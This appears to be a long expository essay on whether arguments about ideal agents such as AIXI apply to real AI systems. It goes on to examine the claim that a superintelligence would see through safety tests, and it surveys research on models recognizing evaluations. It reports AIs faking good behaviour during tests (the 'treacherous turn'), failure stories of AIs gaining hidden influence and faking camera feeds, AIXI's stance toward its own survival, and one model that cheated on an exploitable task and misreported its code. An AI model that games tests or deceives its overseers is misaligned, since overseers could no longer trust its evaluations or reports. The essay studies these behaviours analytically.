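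An infinite limit describes a finite system well only if the limit becomes accurate before some other effect takes over. On a roulette wheel 2 meters around, the arcs become narrower than an atom when N reaches about 20 billion, and the model makes no sense beyond that, but the probability is practically 1/2 long before then. Sometimes the new effect arrives sooner. As a magnet approaches the temperature at which it loses its magnetism, the regions in which its atoms point the same way grow. While these regions are much smaller than the sample, it behaves as if it were infinite. In a thin film, once the regions are as thick as the film, it starts to behave like a two-dimensional material instead of a three-dimensional one.

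The ball in a fluid shows how misleading this can be. At a Reynolds number of a few hundred thousand, its boundary layer becomes turbulent and stays attached to the surface for longer, so the drag coefficient falls to around 0.1. It rises again at higher Reynolds numbers. Someone who measured only the fall might think the drag was approaching d'Alembert's result of zero.

### What carries over to agents

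The mathematics of limits applies to any quantity that depends on a parameter, whether that parameter is a number of molecules or the amount of computation an agent has. Anyone who applies a theorem about an ideal agent to real ones therefore has to show that finite agents approach the ideal in the respect that matters. The fact that no real agent is perfectly rational doesn't refute a prediction based on one that is, just as the fact that a kettle holds finitely many molecules doesn't refute the prediction that it will boil.

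The physics is only an analogy, so it can't justify the same confidence about agents. Physicists trust the infinite model of boiling because they have observed boiling many times, can count the molecules, and have a theory that also covers finite systems. We have no such record for agents, and since capability probably isn't a single number, it isn't clear what we would be increasing. The analogy also doesn't show whether a particular kind of agent approaches the ideal, like the plate, or doesn't, like the ball.

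There may also be more than one way to approach the ideal. Batterman points out that the order of two limits can matter. If we make a magnet infinitely large and then bring it to its critical temperature, we get a perfect phase transition, but if we change the temperature first, with the size fixed, we never get one, however large the magnet is.

Something similar happens when an agent can examine N plans and its problem has M possible plans. If N grows without limit while M stays fixed, the agent eventually examines every plan. If M grows without limit while N stays fixed, the fraction it examines shrinks to zero. In a theorem about an agent with unlimited computation in a fixed world, N grows first. That suits a chess ending with only a few pieces, where computers have already worked out perfect play. It suits a market less well, because the other traders can get faster computers too, and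 each new strategy gives everyone more plans to consider.

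## Ideal agents as models of real ones

In 1950, Claude Shannon published the first paper on computer chess, which explains how to play the game perfectly. The computer follows every legal continuation to a win, a loss or a draw, and then works backward. It gives each position the best result that the player to move can reach from there, until it knows the best move on the current board. The number of continuations is finite because the rules declare a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. But no computer could follow them all, so Shannon went on to describe shorter searches that estimate who is ahead, for instance by counting pieces. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 47 years later, after programmers had come up with several new ideas.

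In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He correctly concluded that a person was inside it, but he also claimed to prove that no machine could play chess. He argued that gears can do arithmetic because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas in chess no move follows necessarily from the position. Poe had noticed that chess is hard because there are so many possible moves, but he didn't see that a machine could go through them one by one. A faster machine wouldn't have helped him, because he didn't know what it should calculate.

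Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, call a method like Shannon's an unbounded solution and recommend looking for one first. They argue that if you can't say what program you would run on an unlimited computer, you are still confused about the problem, because an unlimited computer can solve anything that a limited one can. The method is only useful while that confusion lasts. For example, engineers already have working code for steering real cars, so nobody needs a theory of how an infinitely fast computer would steer one across a flat plane.

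The same researchers warn about several ways the method can go wrong. Nobody can run the program, so mistakes that a test would have exposed can go unnoticed. A theorist can hide the hard part in a symbol, for instance by writing G(m) for "the ideal goodness of move m" and never explaining how to calculate it. A theorist can also make an assumption that removes the hard part. For example, it is easy to explain how an agent could trust a smarter successor that it is about to build if the agent can simulate the successor exactly. But then the agent has to be larger than its successor, so the explanation doesn't show how it could trust a smarter one.

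### AIXI step by step

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, does for general intelligence what Shannon's search did for chess. The agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, receives an observation and a reward, and acts again, until some final step. At each turn, AIXI does the following:

1. It lists every program that could be producing its observations and rewards in response to its actions.
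2. It gives each program that is ℓ bits long a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so every extra bit halves the weight.
3. It deletes the programs whose output disagrees with what has happened so far. This is Bayes' rule for the case where each hypothesis predicts exactly one result.
4. It considers every plan for its remaining actions, including plans that depend on what it observes later, and takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected reward.

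Hutter's formula has many nested sums, but it amounts to choosing the plan π that maximizes

V(π) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × R(q, π)

The sum covers every program q that fits the history, and R(q, π) is the total reward that q would give from now on if the agent followed π.

Suppose only two programs fit what AIXI has seen, one 3 bits long and the other 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so their probabilities are 80% and 20%. Under the shorter program, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives nothing. Under the longer one, the right button gives 10 and the left gives nothing. With ten presses remaining, always pressing left has an expected reward of 8. Pressing right once, and then pressing whichever button gives a reward, has an expected reward of 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 9 = 27.2, and no other plan does better. AIXI therefore presses right first, even though that button is less likely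 to give a reward.

No computer of any size could run AIXI exactly, because some programs run forever without producing anything and there is no general way to tell which ones. Hutter also defined a computable version that considers only programs up to l bits long that take at most t steps per move. It needs roughly t × 2^l steps per move, which for programs of up to 1,000 bits is about 10^301 times the limit for a single program.

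There is also more than one version of AIXI, because its starting beliefs depend on the programming language used to measure the length of programs. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that some languages make AIXI nearly certain that departing from a fixed routine leads to zero reward forever. It then follows the routine for as long as it expects some reward from doing so, and never discovers its mistake. So even unlimited computation doesn't guarantee sensible behavior if the starting beliefs are bad enough.

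### What AIXI leaves out

The programs that AIXI considers take in actions and return observations and rewards. They describe a world that doesn't include the agent's own reasoning. If a robot were controlled by a very good approximation of AIXI running on a computer in its chest, it could drop an anvil on that computer. The programs might predict a dark picture afterward, or a normal one, but none of them would represent the destruction of the computer choosing the actions. The robot couldn't learn this from its own experience either, because the anvil would destroy the computer it learns with. People call this the anvil problem.

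Self-preservation is one of the main predictions of limit arguments about capable agents, but nothing in AIXI's definition guarantees it. The closest thing to death in AIXI's mathematics is a program that stops producing output. Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter analyzed this case in 2016 and found that AIXI's formula in effect gives death a reward of zero. An agent that expects a reward of 0.4 on each of ten remaining steps values living at 4 and dying at 0, so it avoids death. If every reward is lowered by 1, living is worth −6 and dying is still worth 0, so the agent seeks death, even though its preferences among the ways of staying alive haven't changed. Martin, Everitt and Hutter also proved that the agent grows more confident over time that it will survive.

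A system that has read about data centers can work out that it runs in one, but AIXI, the ideal agent, has no way to represent such a fact about itself. AIXI's behavior therefore doesn't show that real AI systems will be careless about their survival. MIRI's researchers described specifying an agent that is part of its own world as an unsolved problem, even with unlimited computation.

An ideal agent also has no desire for more hardware. No published source seems to make this point in connection with limit arguments, so the example here is only an illustration. Suppose an agent with C units of computation achieves its goal with probability 1 − 1/C. Doubling its hardware raises that probability from 90% to 95% when C is 10, and from 99.9% to 99.95% when C is 1,000. Every finite agent gains from more hardware and an agent with unlimited computation gains nothing, so the limit is singular if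 we ask whether the agent wants more. It is regular if we ask how much the agent wants it, because the benefit shrinks smoothly to zero. If each doubling also lowers the agent's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, the agent stops when C reaches 500. Someone who studied only AIXI would conclude that intelligent agents don't want more hardware, although cognitive enhancement is one of Bostrom's five convergent means.

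Other predictions about ideal agents do apply to real ones. In a 2021 discussion with Shah, Yudkowsky said that MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games and video games without being told the rules, would be dangerous at a much larger scale for essentially the same reasons as AIXI. A player of Super Mario Bros. stomps on enemies, the Goombas, because they are in the way, and he expected the program to treat people similarly if they got in the way of its goal. Shah accepted this on the assumption that the program had a bad goal, and asked what goal it would have and how training would have produced it. Yudkowsky replied that this would be very hard to guess in advance, just as nobody could have predicted what people are like from knowing only that evolution favors reproduction.

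AIXI doesn't help answer Shah's question, because its definition includes the goal of maximizing a reward signal. A trained network's goal, if it has one, depends on how its developers trained it.

### The heat-engine comparison

Nobody expects to build AIXI, but nobody expects to build a perfect heat engine either, and engineers still find the perfect engine useful. A heat engine takes in heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and releases the rest to something cold. The physicist Sadi Carnot's work in the 1820s led to a limit on how much of the heat it can turn into work:

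maximum efficiency = 1 − (cold temperature / hot temperature)

An engine running between 600 K and 300 K can turn at most 50% of the heat it takes in into work. Heat carries entropy equal to the amount of heat divided by its temperature, and an engine that runs in repeated cycles has to get rid of all the entropy it takes in. If it takes in 1,000 joules at 600 K, it receives about 1.67 joules per kelvin of entropy. It has to release at least 500 joules at 300 K to carry that much away, which leaves at most 500 for work.

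This limit applies to every design, so you can reject an inventor's claim of 60% efficiency between these temperatures without opening the machine. But you can't tell from the limit whether an engine's efficiency is 10% or 45%, or whether it has pistons or a turbine. A perfect engine would also have to run infinitely slowly, so it would produce no power. In a simple model where heat takes time to flow in and out, the engine that produces the most power between these temperatures has an efficiency of 1 − √(300/600), or about 29%. An engineer who wants power would therefore be wrong to aim for an efficiency as close as possible to 50%.

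Reasoning has similar limits, such as the minimum number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the right explanation. That minimum rules out some claims about a brilliant detective, but you can't use it to predict which questions the detective will ask. Arguments about the limit of intelligence usually depend on what the agent will do, so a bound on its performance isn't enough.

The comparison is more useful for agents that come very close to the bound. An engine that got 499 joules of work from those 1,000 joules would need to have almost no friction and take in its heat at very nearly 600 K, no matter who designed it. Similarly, an agent whose results were almost as good as possible would have to choose much as the ideal agent does wherever the choice mattered. But beating people doesn't show that an agent is that close to the ideal, since KataGo beat every professional while it was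 still losing ring-shaped groups of stones.

Shah has said that he isn't sure there is an ideal reasoner analogous to Carnot's engine. Even if there is, he thought it unlikely that people would discover it, understand it well and use it to improve machine learning before powerful AI arrives by other means. He agreed that more advanced agents should, other things being equal, act more like ideal ones, but he didn't think this implies that their utility functions are simple. He would be extremely surprised if developers built a powerful AI that responded to "make paperclips" by maximizing the number of paperclips at the end of the universe.

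### Momentum or fitness

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo named this disagreement "realism about rationality". People also disagree about what the disagreement is, which is why the wiki page on it is titled *Something like realism about rationality*. Ngo contrasted momentum with evolutionary fitness. Momentum has a precise definition, and physicists can prove things about it. Fitness is central to biology, but no one can write down a simple equation for an organism's fitness, because it depends on practically everything about the organism and its environment. A realist about rationality thinks intelligence is more like momentum.

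Ngo thought it was more like fitness, partly because human brains and neural networks are both messy. People often predict each other well by assuming the other person has consistent beliefs and goals. He asked whether applying that model to a much smarter agent is like using Newton's physics where relativity is slightly more accurate, or like cavemen using their physical intuitions to reason about outer space.

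Even if intelligence is like fitness, some general predictions may still hold. Biologists don't need an equation for fitness to explain why many species have about as many males as females. If males are rare, the average male has more offspring than the average female, so parents who have extra sons get more grandchildren, and the shortage disappears. But the prediction depends on conditions. In some wasps, brothers compete to mate with their sisters, so mothers do better by producing mostly daughters. A limit argument can work the same way, as long as the person making it knows the conditions.

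One reader defended realism with an analogy to astronomy. Suppose that, long ago, one group believed planets move in circles because circles are the simplest shape, and another believed nature is too complicated for any exact rule. The first group was wrong about circles but right to look for an exact rule. This is a fair reply, although it relies on choosing a field where a simple law turned up.

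In another 2021 discussion, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about how far to trust abstractions like the expected utility maximizer. As an example, Ngo cited Yudkowsky's earlier writing about AI that repeatedly improves itself, noting that AI had since become much more capable without any such process, because companies trained networks on far more hardware. Yudkowsky answered that his argument had been about how much further AI could go once it was capable enough, and that he still thought it was right. Ngo replied that a forecast also needs the premise that nothing else will make the argument much less relevant, and that without this premise, a correct argument about one subject becomes an incorrect argument about what will happen.

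Ngo also asked what successful predictions expected utility theory has made. Yudkowsky answered that it predicts that people want some things more than others, and that people who want money will look for ways around rules that stop them making it. Ngo objected that everyone already knew this, so it was weak evidence for a theory with such dramatic implications. Yudkowsky said there are only two major examples of general optimization to learn from, natural selection and human beings, and that refusing to use them means relying on some other, unstated theory. He claimed less certainty than he would in physics, saying that if the question were about thermodynamics, he would simply say that the other person was describing a perpetual motion machine, and there would be no debate.

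In a later exchange, Yudkowsky said the proper question was how we know that a real system ends up close to the abstraction. We need to know this about any limit, but the examples he gave Ngo don't establish it for AI systems. Ngo thought they first had to ask whether Yudkowsky's abstraction was defined clearly enough to make predictions at all.

Ngo now says he endorses something very close to the realism he once criticized, and that people should treat fields such as sociology and ethics much more like physics.

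### Theories of bounded agents

Another approach starts with limited agents instead of correcting an unlimited one. In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a standard called bounded optimality. For a given machine, set of environments and way of scoring results, the optimal program is the one with the highest expected score when run on that machine. Suppose one program takes 1 second to find a plan worth 80 points and another takes 60 seconds to find a plan worth 100. If the agent has 10 seconds, the first program is optimal. On a machine ten times faster, the second program finishes in 6 seconds and becomes optimal. What the best agent does therefore depends on its hardware and deadlines, so "the best possible agent" is undefined until you specify them.

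The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply a similar standard to people in an approach called resource-rational analysis. They ask which mental shortcuts would make the best use of a brain's limited time and effort, then check whether people use them. One example is anchoring, where people start from a number they have just heard and adjust it too little.

Suppose your first guess is too high by 16 and each adjustment halves the error. You lose 1 point for each unit of error and 1.5 points for the effort of each adjustment. Your total loss is 16 with no adjustment, 9.5 with one, 7 with two, 6.5 with three and 7 with four. The best policy is to stop after three, when your guess is still too high by 2. Anyone who knows your starting point can predict which way you will be wrong, so you are not epistemically efficient, even though you couldn't use your time any better. If you lost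 a tenth as many points for each adjustment, the best policy would be to make six, leaving an error of 0.25.

Critics can object that some assumption about costs will make almost any behavior look optimal, just as some utility function fits the behavior of Dennett's lectern. The approach is testable only when researchers measure or fix the costs before they look at the behavior.

Ordinary probability theory requires an agent to give every provable mathematical statement a probability of 1, including ones that nobody could prove in a lifetime. *Logical Induction*, a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant and other MIRI researchers, describes a reasoner that doesn't have to meet this requirement. Its probabilities are like prices in a market where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. It sets these prices so that no trading strategy that a computer can run reasonably fast will earn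 unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. If the digits of pi have no pattern that a fast program can exploit, the reasoner learns to give each possible value of a distant digit a probability of about 10% until it has time to calculate the answer.

The guarantee is a version of market efficiency relative to fast traders instead of people. It allows mistakes at any particular time, as long as no fast trader can profit from them forever. Garrabrant and his colleagues also describe an algorithm that meets the standard, but it is far too slow to use.

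Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer extended this idea from beliefs to decisions in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). One of their reasons was that perfect reasoning can lead to contradictions when the world contains a description of the agent. Suppose a machine has read your program and puts $10 in whichever of two boxes it predicts you won't choose. If you could work out in advance that you would choose the left box, you would know that the money was in the right box and choose that instead.

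"A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality" describes an agent that faces a long series of decisions and considers hypotheses that each recommend an action and promise a reward. The agent must repeatedly test every hypothesis that a computer can evaluate reasonably fast, and follow the ones that keep their promises. The paper proves that such an agent learns to value lotteries at their average payoff, and that a group of these agents can settle into a wide range of strategies when they play against each other. Being rational in this sense therefore doesn't determine what the agents will do. Repeated testing is reasonable for bets on the digits of pi, but not when a test could destroy the agent, as when a robot tests whether dropping an anvil on itself brings a reward.

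### Whether intelligence has a final form

All of these theories describe something that agents could approach as they improve. Kaarel Hänni, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that such a thing exists. In a series of notes, he argues that the question of how to think is infinite, as mathematics is, so any finite understanding covers only a negligible part of it. Thinkers keep inventing new concepts and methods, which change what it means to think well. Hänni suggests picturing a mind's development as a path that runs off to infinity in a space that keeps gaining dimensions, rather than as movement toward a fixed point. He admits that the notes' titles are deliberately hyperbolic, and that his view has trouble explaining why being good at things seems to have a certain unity.

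One reply is that a fairly simple learning algorithm can discover all these ways of thinking, and that the human genome already builds one. There may be no ideal version of the algorithm, because the best settings depend on the task. For example, an algorithm that generalizes from two examples does well in a regular world and badly in a random one. But many settings work well enough. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, became far better than any human player even though nobody found the perfect settings for it.

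If Hänni is right, very capable agents have no final form, so we can't predict what they will do by describing one. But they could still have properties in common. The whole numbers go on forever without approaching a limit, yet all of them after 1,000 are greater than 1,000. A capability threshold requires only a property that persists in this way, however much the agents' ways of thinking change.

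## "A superintelligence would see through that" as a reply to safety proposals

Suppose a company plans to run a new AI system in a simulated world for a year and to release it only if it behaves well. A common reply is that a superintelligence would work out that the world was a simulation and would behave well until its release. People give the same reply to many other proposals that depend on an AI not knowing something. It has this form:

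1. The proposal works only if the AI doesn't realize fact F.
2. A sufficiently capable AI would realize F.
3. So the proposal fails if the AI is sufficiently capable.

Here F is "this world is a simulation". Some proposals have no F. For example, a program that can only return translated text is limited in the same way whether or not it knows about the limit, so anyone who thinks the limit will fail needs a different argument.

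The first premise also assumes that the AI wants something the testers would object to. Someone who always returns lost wallets will return one even if she notices a hidden camera beside it. If the AI is like her, the testers will correctly conclude from the simulated year that it is safe, even though it knows it is in a simulation. But a thief who notices the camera returns the wallet too, so the testers can't tell the two apart. If the premises are true, passing the test is not evidence that the AI is safe, but it doesn't follow that the AI is dangerous.

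### Stress tests and predictions

Some people use the reply as a stress test, asking whether the proposal would break at some level of capability. Others use it to predict that the proposal will break on the system somebody is about to build. If the simulation would fool the company's system but not a far more capable one, the proposal fails the stress test but the prediction is false.

In Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Yudkowsky asks what an AI would do if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If the result would be a catastrophe, he treats that as a bug in the design, however unlikely the AI is to gain such powers. Similarly, if NASA found that a rocket's engines would explode when four planets lined up, the engineers would fix the program even if no such alignment was due for a century. Yudkowsky accepts estimating what a real AI can do, but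 he thinks people should rely on those estimates only for backup precautions. He argues that guesses about what an AI will fail to figure out shouldn't be "load-bearing premises" of its safety.

This test requires an AI that wouldn't want to get past the barrier, or that would stop and ask people first. The barrier doesn't have to be able to hold an omnipotent AI, so the test isn't like requiring a bridge to survive an infinite load. No bridge could do that, and engineers build bridges anyway. The comparison also leaves out that an AI that wants to get around a restriction keeps looking for a way, whereas the load on a bridge isn't trying to make it fail.

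A commenter on the page made the more practical objection that an AI system may consist of many interacting parts, and that it is ambitious to demand safety even if one part becomes omniscient while the others stay as they are. The commenter didn't expect such large gaps to open unnoticed, and thought people could say fairly precisely how large a gap was acceptable. The reply was that a well-designed system should detect when one part gets too far ahead, and then limit that part or suspend itself.

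Passing the omnipotence test isn't sufficient for safety either. An AI that knew every fact would never give a patient a drug he was allergic to, but a less knowledgeable AI with the same good intentions might. A commenter on another Arbital page observed that Yudkowsky often describes safety problems as hard specifically for agents that are not yet efficient, especially at predicting people.

Paul Christiano describes a less extreme stress test in *My research methodology*. He thinks of a method for training an AI, then tries to tell a plausible story in which the method produces a system that strategically deceives people and resists correction. If he succeeds, he rejects the method and looks for another.

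In one of Christiano's examples, an AI learns to predict what its cameras will show after each possible action. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI looks for actions that lead to highly rated ones. In his failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters, so it finds a plan that gains influence in ways they can't recognize and uses that influence to make the cameras show a pleasant fiction. The fiction gets the highest rating because it looks better than any real future. Christiano thinks something like this is pretty likely eventually but far from certain. He still rejects the method, because the story doesn't contradict anything he knows about the world.

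Computer scientists do something similar when they study an algorithm's worst case. Quicksort, a common way to sort a list, picks one item, separates the rest into those that belong before it and those that belong after, and repeats this on each group. If it always picks the first item, sorting a million items takes about 25 million comparisons on average when they are in random order, but 500 billion when they are already sorted. A programmer can ignore the worst case if the lists will be random, but not if they come from somebody trying to slow the program down. Similarly, Christiano's stories matter most if an AI is searching for the kind of plan they describe.

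Using a stress test to predict what a particular system will do also requires showing that evidence of F reaches the system, that the system can interpret it, and that the system has a goal that would make it act on what it learns. Christiano put the chance of finding a training method with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. Even if nobody finds one, that would not imply that the next system will deceive anyone.

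### What seeing through requires

To realize that it is in a test, an AI needs evidence, and Bayes' rule determines how much the evidence can tell it:

odds of a test afterwards = odds beforehand × (ratio for clue 1) × (ratio for clue 2) × ...

The ratio for a clue is how many times more likely the clue is in a test than in real use. Suppose the AI starts with even odds that it is in a test, and each clue has a ratio of 1.1. One clue hardly changes its opinion, but fifty independent clues multiply the odds by 1.1^50, or about 117, which makes the AI more than 99% sure that it is being tested. This is the best case for the reply, because testers who examined the clues one at a time might find none of them suspicious.

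The result depends heavily on the details:

| Situation | Odds of a test after fifty clues |
|---|---|
| Each ratio is 1.1 and the clues are independent | 117 to 1 |
| Each ratio is 1.01 | 1.6 to 1 |
| Each ratio is 1.1, but the clues come in five groups of ten that always appear together | 1.6 to 1 |
| Each ratio is 1.1, but only one situation in 10,000 is a test | 1 to 85 |
| Tests and real use look identical | 1 to 1 |

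A more intelligent AI can find clues that others miss, and can estimate the ratios more accurately if it knows what tests and real use are like. In the last row every ratio is exactly 1, so there are no clues to find, as with the videos of the falling apple.

Some secrets can't be worked out by reasoning. If a computer picks a 128-bit key at random, there are about 3.4 × 10^38 equally likely possibilities, and an agent that tried a billion billion keys per second would need over 5 trillion years on average to find the right one. It might still get the key from a person who knows it, or find a flaw in the way the computer chose it. But whether it could do either depends on those people or that computer, so the claim that it would see through the secret has to be checked against facts about them.

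Whether an AI could detect a nearly perfect simulation is less clear. In a forum argument, a writer called dxu considered an ideal reasoner that, like AIXI, gives shorter programs more weight. A program that describes a universe is shorter than one that must also find a civilization in it and a particular simulation that the civilization is running, so the ideal reasoner leans toward believing its world is real. dxu also argued that most simulations would contain noticeable errors, so a reasoner that found none could rule most of them out. But this requires distinguishing very good simulations from perfect ones, which dxu called "a feat which bounded reasoners cannot replicate".

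dxu didn't prove this. If it is true, something that holds for an ideal agent fails for every real one, and even a superintelligence could not see through a good enough simulation. However, the argument was about simulators who devote whole planets to the work. A company's test environment is much cruder, so a bounded agent may have plenty to notice.

An AI with bad intentions also has to be right about when it is *not* in a test. Suppose it gains 1 by misbehaving in real use and loses 9 by misbehaving in a test, because people then retrain it. It misbehaves only if it is more than 90% sure that the situation is real. If it can't tell tests from real use and believes that a fifth of situations are tests, it behaves well everywhere. If it believes instead that tests are very rare, it misbehaves everywhere, and the testers catch it.

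### Whether anything could refute the reply

People fear that the simulated year will be followed by what Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn", in which an unfriendly AI behaves well while it is weak and reveals its goals only when people can no longer stop it. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), the legal scholar John Danaher compares this idea to an argument in the philosophy of religion.

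Some philosophers argue that a good and all-powerful God doesn't exist because some suffering, such as that of a deer in a forest fire that nobody sees, seems to serve no purpose. Sceptical theists answer that people know too little to judge whether it is pointless. In both debates, one side infers how things are from how they seem, and the other replies that human minds are too limited to make that inference when a far greater mind is involved.

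Critics say this answer undermines sceptical theists' ability to make moral decisions. Suppose one of them finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding. If she can't judge whether the suffering serves some greater good, she has no basis for deciding whether to help. Danaher argues that the treacherous turn may create a similar problem, though only for beliefs about AI. If an AI can hide how intelligent it is, then Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing program Watson might already have been doing so when he wrote.

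Danaher sees two ways to respond. One is to conclude that the idea is absurd, and to ignore it as people rightly ignore, in daily life, David Hume's point that past sunrises don't prove the sun will rise tomorrow. The other is to accept the idea and conclude that people should be far more worried than Bostrom is, and should stop all AI research. Danaher doesn't choose between them, but he thinks people on both sides need to decide how likely a scenario has to be before it counts. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the same complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, though they have an interest in the matter, since they have their own AI company and published the essay on its website.

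When the reply is used as a stress test, people can refute it by showing that the proposal doesn't depend on F or that the failure story is impossible. Christiano found that one of his own stories was impossible. In it, an AI predicts the world by simulating it atom by atom. He realized that the AI's computer is part of the world, so the simulation would have to contain itself in full detail, which can't be done. He discarded the story, although he thought a more complicated version probably survived.

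As a prediction, the reply also differs from Hume's doubt, because the sun doesn't behave differently when astronomers are watching. A better comparison is a restaurant that knows when the health inspector is coming. Announced visits are weak evidence that the restaurant is clean, but it is still possible to find out.

The strength of the evidence from a passed test depends on how often an unsafe AI would recognize the test, which researchers can try to measure. Suppose a safe AI always passes, and an unsafe one passes only when it recognizes the test, which happens with probability r. Each pass then multiplies the odds that the AI is safe by 1/r. If r is 50%, passing ten independent tests multiplies the odds by 1,024. If r is 90%, it multiplies them by only 2.9, and if r is 100%, passing provides no evidence. Real tests resemble each other, so an AI that recognizes one will probably recognize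 others, and ten passes are weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

This also answers Danaher's worry about Watson. To fake good behavior, a system has to know that it has programmers, foresee that they might stop it, and guess what they want to see. We had no reason to think Watson, a quiz program, could do any of this. More recent systems can do some of it, so we have more reason to be suspicious of them.

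Danaher's objection keeps some force for the most capable AIs. An AI that was good enough at hiding things could hide that it recognizes tests, which would make r look lower than it is. Anyone who claims that a particular system does this needs evidence other than its behavior, such as how its developers trained it or what researchers find inside the network.

### How well models recognize tests

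Researchers often measure this ability by asking a model to rate how likely each conversation in a set is to be a test. They summarize the ratings with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues did the first systematic study of whether models can tell evaluations from real use, testing nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues report in *EvalDetectBench* (2026) that the best AUROC in that study was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agentic transcripts, in which an AI carries out a task instead of just chatting.

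Li and colleagues ran their own study on 12 models, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Needham and colleagues had asked every model the same five questions, but Li and colleagues chose up to five for each model, based on which worked best for it in a sample of the data. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. Anthropic's scores rose from 0.76 to 0.89, the lowest and highest in the study.

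These studies partly measure writing style. Every model that Li and colleagues used as a judge rated real conversations written by Claude as less like tests than those written by other companies' models. In one of their experiments, the writer's identity accounted for about 11% of the variation in the ratings. They treat their scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, since a model that can't recognize a test when asked is unlikely to do so unasked. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which Li and colleagues say nobody has tested.

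A cautious AI with a score of 0.89 would still have a lot of doubt about whether a conversation was a test. If the ratings for tests and for real conversations follow bell curves of equal width, a model that mistakes at most 1% of tests for real use could identify only about 28% of real conversations. This calculation is only illustrative, and an AI that worked on one project for weeks would see far more clues than a single transcript contains.

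Researchers also count how often models mention, without being asked, that they may be in a test. Li and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet do this in up to a third of runs in some tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes the model's safety testing, reports that the share rose from 20% to 80% during training. These counts are a lower limit, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

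For later models, Anthropic examined the network's internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading those states reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped something it chose to do.

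| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how far to discount the audit. In another case, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the tests.

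### What models do when they recognize a test

The same paper cites a 2026 study by Nayan and colleagues, who found that the abilities to recognize a test, act on that recognition and control it vary independently.

In 2025, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI edited models' written reasoning to add or remove passages about being tested. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), this changed how often the models took covert actions, so awareness of being tested was a cause of their behavior as well as a sign of it. But the paper also cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who ran a similar experiment on freely available reasoning models and found at most small effects on their answers.

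A small experiment suggests that the effect may be growing. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat. In some runs the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agents' behavior. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work, which covers a single environment, very tentative. On an ordinary programming task with an exploitable flaw, Fable 5.2 still cheated. It also misreported some of its solutions, claiming to use slightly different numbers from the ones in its code. peralice found this by reading the code, so the model was willing to deceive people but not skilled enough to get past a careful reader.

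Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November 2026 OpenAI study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings in a test and in similar situations from anonymized records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models mentioned being in a test in 57–84% of the test cases and 5–24% of the real ones. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, which is the opposite of the usual fear that models behave better when they think they are being tested.

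The model's guess about the purpose of the test mattered. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61% of the time. Sometimes a model thought it was being tested on resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in text that the model reads. It then succeeded only 23% of the time, presumably because it thought it was supposed to ignore the warning. So these models had realized that they were in a test but often hadn't worked out what the testers wanted. For the reply to hold, an AI has to do both.

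Hsu and Arnesen's method compares what a model does in tests with what it does in use, so it doesn't depend on the model admitting anything. They say that they matched test cases to real ones only approximately, and that six models are too few for firm conclusions. The method also needs records of real use, which don't exist until people use the model. A model waiting for an opportunity that hadn't yet come up would leave the same records as a model that wasn't waiting.

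## Hopeful conclusions from the same premise

People who expect advanced AI to go well often reason the same way as the people they disagree with. They suppose that an AI is intelligent enough to realize something, then conclude that it will be kind, or at least harmless. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett describe an unspoken assumption that better performance brings better morals. Five versions of the hopeful argument are common.

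| A superintelligence would realize | So it would |
|---|---|
| what people meant by their instructions | do what they meant |
| which actions are morally right | act morally |
| that people are interesting | keep them around |
| that trading with people pays | cooperate with them |
| that powerful agents share certain norms | follow those norms |

The standard objection is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that an agent of almost any intelligence could have "more or less any final goal".

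### The case for the orthogonality thesis

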